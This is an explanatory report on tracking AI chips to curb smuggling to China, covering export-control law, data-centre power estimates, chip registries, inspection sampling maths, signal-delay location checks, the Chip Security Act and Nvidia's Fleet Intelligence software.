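If monitoring is possible only at a few companies, it depends on the governments with authority over them. The United States cannot control the whole chain alone, since the lithography machines come from the Netherlands and most of the chips from Taiwan. It has tried to extend its control through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. By December 2024 the rule covered chipmaking equipment containing any American-origin chip, a category defined so broadly that it included practically every chip in the world.

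US allies have much weaker export control powers, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. None has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. The EU has no counterpart to the Entity List and must use sanctions to restrict particular companies. Changes to the international control list for conventional weapons and related goods require consensus among its members, including Russia, and an addition can take up to three years. The Netherlands and Japan have nevertheless used their national laws to restrict chipmaking equipment, so CSIS does not think a lack of legal authority fully explains why allies have done less, since willingness and enforcement staff also matter.

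Export controls are easier to agree on when few countries make the technology. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan could negotiate restrictions on lithography, which would have been impossible if thirty countries made the machines. But one government can undo the system by changing its mind. Washington introduced a worldwide licensing framework for AI chips in January 2025, dropped it in May, and later allowed H200 sales to China with a 25 per cent tariff. Chatham House argues that controls on AI infrastructure work only as long as Washington or Beijing wants them to, and advises other countries not to rely on either.

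The companies have their own interests. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and its sales there more than doubled between the second and third quarters. A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, could block many of those sales. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, has discussed the bill with Trump and members of Congress, and says protecting the Dutch chip industry is in everyone's interest. A government that relies on a company for its figures should be able to check them, though none of this means that ASML conceals sales.

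### What tracking data centres can add

Large AI data centres offer a possible check at the other end of the chain. They need substantial buildings, cooling equipment, a power supply and usually permits, so researchers can find many of them in satellite images and public documents. Epoch AI uses data on the operating capacity of large data centres to estimate how many chips Elon Musk's company xAI owns. It also uses Amazon's data centres to set a minimum for the number of Amazon's own chips, about which sales figures provide little information.

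The simplest way to estimate how many AI chips a data centre holds is from its power supply. A server with eight H100s draws about 10.2 kilowatts, so a site that can supply its servers with 100 megawatts can run up to about 78,000 H100s. The estimate is rougher if the researcher does not know which chips are inside. The actual number may also differ from the site's capacity, because chips may arrive months before the owner can install them and most large data centres do mainly ordinary computing.

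This kind of evidence could be most useful for testing a buyer's story, such as the allegedly false leases in the Supermicro case. If Company-1's $2.5 billion worth of servers had all held H100s at about $35,000 per chip, they would have contained roughly 71,000 chips and needed about 91 megawatts before cooling. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Because the orders were confidential, only Supermicro, Nvidia or a government could have made this comparison at the time. They could have asked where such a site was, or which smaller sites together had that much power.

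Finding the same chips in China would be much harder. The 2,400 H100s that one Chinese company ordered through Malaysia would need only about 3 megawatts, which many ordinary data centres and factories could supply. Some sites may be underground or inside other industrial buildings. Even if researchers found the right building, its exterior would not show whether the chips inside were smuggled, licensed or made by Huawei.

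Outsiders also cannot see who is using the chips. Epoch AI's ownership figures group all Chinese buyers together and leave out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* describes a separate project that estimates how much computing power AI developers use, including what they rent. It covers only five developers, all of them American or owned by American companies. A Chinese developer renting chips in Malaysia would appear in neither set of figures, even if the building were visible and its owner well known.

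## Chip registries and location checks

Evidence on smuggled AI chips is patchy because researchers have to reconstruct the sales afterwards. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) notes that neither exporters nor the Commerce Department can reliably tell who holds a chip once it has left the country. Several proposals would start a record of each chip at the factory and test it with inspections or electronic checks of the chip's location.

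### How a registry would work

A chip registry is an official list with one entry for every chip. The company that designs or makes the chip opens the entry and records the model, an identity number and the first buyer. The seller and the buyer both report every transfer, with the new location and end user. Owners also report the chips they scrap. Officials can compare the two reports of each sale for mismatches, as they could under the UN notification system for Iraq. Inspectors then visit some of the recorded locations to see whether the chips are there.

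A clause in the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, is the nearest thing to an official plan. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June 2026, contains a recent version. The clause would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current end user of each exported AI chip. The department could demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or exporting the chips. The record would exclude chips inside the United States and products not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards.

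A chip registry is only practical if there are few makers. Officials cannot notice that a chip is missing if it was never registered, so they need to know that the list was complete at the start. Nvidia and a handful of other designers could register most of the chips, and officials could check their totals against the number of parts their suppliers delivered. If each chip needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and the three memory makers delivered 6 million stacks, there would be enough for 1 million chips. If only 900,000 were registered, officials would need to account for up to 100,000 more, depending on how many stacks were spoiled or unused. They could not make this comparison for the ordinary electronics in Russian drones, which come from many more manufacturers.

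Inspectors also need a way to identify the chip itself, because smugglers can move serial-number stickers, as they allegedly did in the Supermicro case. Modern AI chips contain a secret key that allows their identity to be verified electronically, so inspectors would not have to rely on the label.

A draft treaty that accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI would extend monitoring to chip factories. The drafters suggest starting with the production of high-bandwidth memory and the main processor, then following the chips through packaging, testing and server assembly. They would also monitor key equipment such as EUV lithography machines. They think this would cause relatively little disruption to other industries, because AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips made by similar processes.

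The draft treaty, written by private authors rather than governments, would normally let member countries sell AI chips to one another, since the chips would stay under monitoring, but not to countries outside the treaty. It is more cautious about chipmaking equipment, because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a country that built factories as a member and then withdrew could go on producing chips for much longer. If monitoring proved impossible, the draft's alternative is a ban on making new AI chips, though even that would require some inspection of factories.

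### How many chips inspectors would have to check

Inspectors could not visit every chip in a registry of millions, but a random sample can reveal a large loss. Suppose 1 per cent of the registered chips are not where the registry puts them. A chip picked at random then has a 99 per cent chance of being in place. The chance that two such chips are both in place is 0.99 × 0.99, and for n chips it is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip, inspectors need to bring that figure down to 0.05:

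0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

They therefore need 299 checks. If 0.1 per cent of the chips are missing, the same calculation with 0.999 gives 2,995. Dividing three by the missing share gives a good approximation.

The size of the registry hardly affects these numbers, provided it is much larger than the sample, but it does affect how many chips a given percentage represents. The 2,400 H100s that one Chinese company obtained through Malaysia would be 0.034 per cent of the roughly 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025. Inspectors would need about 8,700 random checks to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of those 2,400 missing.

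Inspectors could reduce the work by sampling risky countries separately. If Malaysia had 240,000 registered chips (an invented figure), the missing 2,400 would be 1 per cent of the Malaysian total, and 299 checks there would be enough.

The calculation assumes that inspectors choose each chip at random from the whole list. In practice they would check many chips at each site to save travel, because the Commerce Department has so few export control officers in Asia. This can make the test much weaker. Suppose 100 data centres are each registered as holding the same number of chips, but one is empty, so 1 per cent of all chips are missing. Inspectors who choose ten data centres at random and check 30 chips in each make 300 checks, but have only a 10 per cent chance of visiting the empty one.

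Owners must not know in advance which chips the inspectors will choose. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill provides for "periodic" audits, which would not have to be random or at short notice. Rehman is a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, but the Supermicro defendants allegedly set out dummy servers before inspections, which supports the objection.

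The calculation also assumes that inspectors are honest and competent. If bribes or convincing replicas led them to overlook half the missing chips they were sent to check, they would need 598 checks instead of 299. The calculation further assumes that the registry is complete, since a chip that is not listed cannot be selected for inspection.

A chip may be missing because its owner scrapped it or moved it to another building without telling anyone, so its absence does not prove smuggling. If 0.5 per cent of entries were wrong for reasons like these, a sample of 299 would have a 78 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors would have to investigate each case before concluding that a chip had been smuggled, just as analysts had to check the unusual shipments in Pakistan's trade records.

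### Measuring distance by signal delay

Location verification checks where a chip is without anyone having to visit it. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a signal and measures how long the reply takes.

No signal outruns light, which travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the device that answered is no more than 1,500 kilometres away:

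10 × 300 / 2 = 1,500

The true distance is usually much shorter. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, cables seldom run straight, and the equipment needs time to respond. These delays can make a device seem further away than it is, but not nearer, so a fast reply shows that the device is close. A slow reply may only mean that the network is busy.

How quickly a chip must reply to show that it is outside mainland China depends on the landmark's location. Kuala Lumpur is about 2,000 kilometres from the nearest part of the mainland, so a chip that replies to a server there within 10 milliseconds cannot be on the mainland. Bangkok is only about 800 kilometres away, so the chip would have to reply to a server there within about 5 milliseconds.

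Several landmarks can narrow the area further. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the best accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart. Satellite navigation is more precise outdoors, but its signals are easy to fake and too weak to reach chips inside a data centre, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains.

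The delay gives the distance of whichever device replied, so the chip signs its reply with a secret key to identify itself. The check therefore assumes that the key exists only in that chip, that nobody can extract or copy it, and that the software handling it is genuine. CNAS warns that commercial security features are not typically designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, and that they would need significant strengthening.

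There is little public evidence from trials. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips, using Google's cloud servers as landmarks. This suggests the method can work on existing chips and may not need a new network of servers. It does not show how well the method would work against a smuggler who controls the building, or how often chips that are where their owners say they are would fail the check if millions were tested.

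### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025, and Huizenga introduced the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* a week later. Lawmakers have since loosened the House bill considerably. The table compares the original House bill with Huizenga's amendment of June 2026.

| Provision | Bill of May 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
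| What exported chips need | Location verification | A "chip security mechanism", which may be site audits, a reliable company's attestations, signal checks or another method |
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days after the Act becomes law | One year |
| Reports of diversion | Licence holders must report credible information that a chip is in the wrong place or hands, or that someone has tampered with it | Commerce may require reports when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has not been diverted |
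| Stronger mechanisms | Commerce assesses them within one year and must require any it finds appropriate | Commerce assesses them within two years and may require them |
| Record of each chip | Optional | Optional |
| Waiver | None | Possible if the rules put an undue burden on US competitiveness and the case meets other conditions |

The most important change, in the first row, is that the amendment would let Commerce meet the requirement with audits and paperwork, without any electronic check of location. The amendment also does not direct the department to require hardware changes, or features such as a "kill switch" that could disable a chip remotely. Rehman wants the record of each chip to be compulsory, because the record would help with current enforcement and with verifying a later treaty.

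The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment. This has been wrongly described as approval by Congress. The committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) describes only a committee session. A copy of the bill's official history in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* records a 42 to 0 committee vote and lists no vote by the full House.

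Supporters then sought to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, House and Senate leaders agreed to this. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December 2026. Eastland's sources said the Act had changed only minimally, but negotiators had not yet released the final text. Congress still had to pass the defence bill before the Act could become law.

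### The remote-access rule and Nvidia's software

Neither a registry nor a signal check would reveal that a restricted Chinese developer was renting chips abroad. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses part of this problem. It requires licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in countries including China, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). An operator may also need a licence to start serving such a customer with chips it already has. To enforce the rule, officials need to know who rents the chips.

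Nvidia has begun to require some customers to use its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in 2025 mainly for managing data centres. Once a customer installs it, the software estimates a chip's location from the chip's own data and from network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Nvidia does not automatically receive every customer's location data. The same article cites a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners.

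Nvidia went further on 30 November 2026. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that it will require the software at all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia did not give a starting date, list the models covered or say what would happen to companies that refused.

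Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, a figure no outsider has checked. That is about 1.4 per cent of its 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips outside China. The feature that verifies a chip's identity reportedly works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation, so it would not cover the H100 and H200. It is also unclear whether the requirement would apply to a buyer like Company-1 in the Supermicro case, which allegedly ordered servers as if for its own use.

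### Objections and replies

Nvidia's announcement weakened an objection that its own trade association had made a few months earlier. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsors the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine, but it would struggle to argue that tracking is infeasible while requiring its customers to use location software. It is still unclear how hard the software is to deceive.

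The direct cost looks modest. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimates that the necessary software update might cost less than $1 million. It also estimates that signal checks would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Commerce Department would need ten more staff, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031. It puts the cost to companies that need no licence below $214 million a year.

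The Budget Office's estimate excludes what licence holders would spend on the mechanisms, because US law does not treat the conditions of an export licence as a mandate. The ten staff in the estimate would write rules, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Thousands of random inspections abroad would need a separate budget.

Foreign buyers in particular worry about privacy and security. In 2025 the Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, apparently in response to the tracking proposals. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no kill switches or back doors, and argued that both were bad ideas. The concern has a precedent in the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device with a built-in back door to users' private data, which CNAS mentions as an example of what to avoid.

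Supporters answer that a signal check needs neither a kill switch nor a back door. It reveals a rough distance and nothing about the data on the chip. This is a good defence of the signal check but not of the registry. A central record of every exported chip's location and user would be sensitive, because anyone who stole it could see how much computing power each company had and where.

Critics also expect lost sales. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify location, but argues that a government mandate would make American technology look less trustworthy. Resellers have a more immediate concern about delay. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the remote-access rule added another layer of compliance for honest customers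 who had already passed background checks.

Better information could also lead to looser controls. CNAS argues that current rules restrict many harmless buyers because officials cannot tell who has the chips. Huizenga's amendment asks the Commerce Department to recommend where it could relax export rules for chips with security mechanisms. Rudometkin said his company would adopt Nvidia's software if it helped customers get approval. The effect on sales could therefore be positive or negative, and it is too early to tell which from Nvidia's requirement.

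None of these measures would recover the chips already in China. The amendment would apply to chips elsewhere only when someone re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. The H100 demonstration suggests that signal checks could work on older chips if their owners agreed. Otherwise, older chips would remain unchecked until their owners replaced them, which usually takes a few years.

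Buyers who dislike monitoring could turn to other makers, especially Huawei as its chips improve. The amendment therefore requires the Commerce Department to assess foreign competition every year, and the waiver would let the department suspend the requirements if unmonitored foreign chips became plentiful enough. Suspending them would protect American sales but end the monitoring. The draft treaty would instead apply the same monitoring to every maker in its member countries, which would include Huawei only if China joined.
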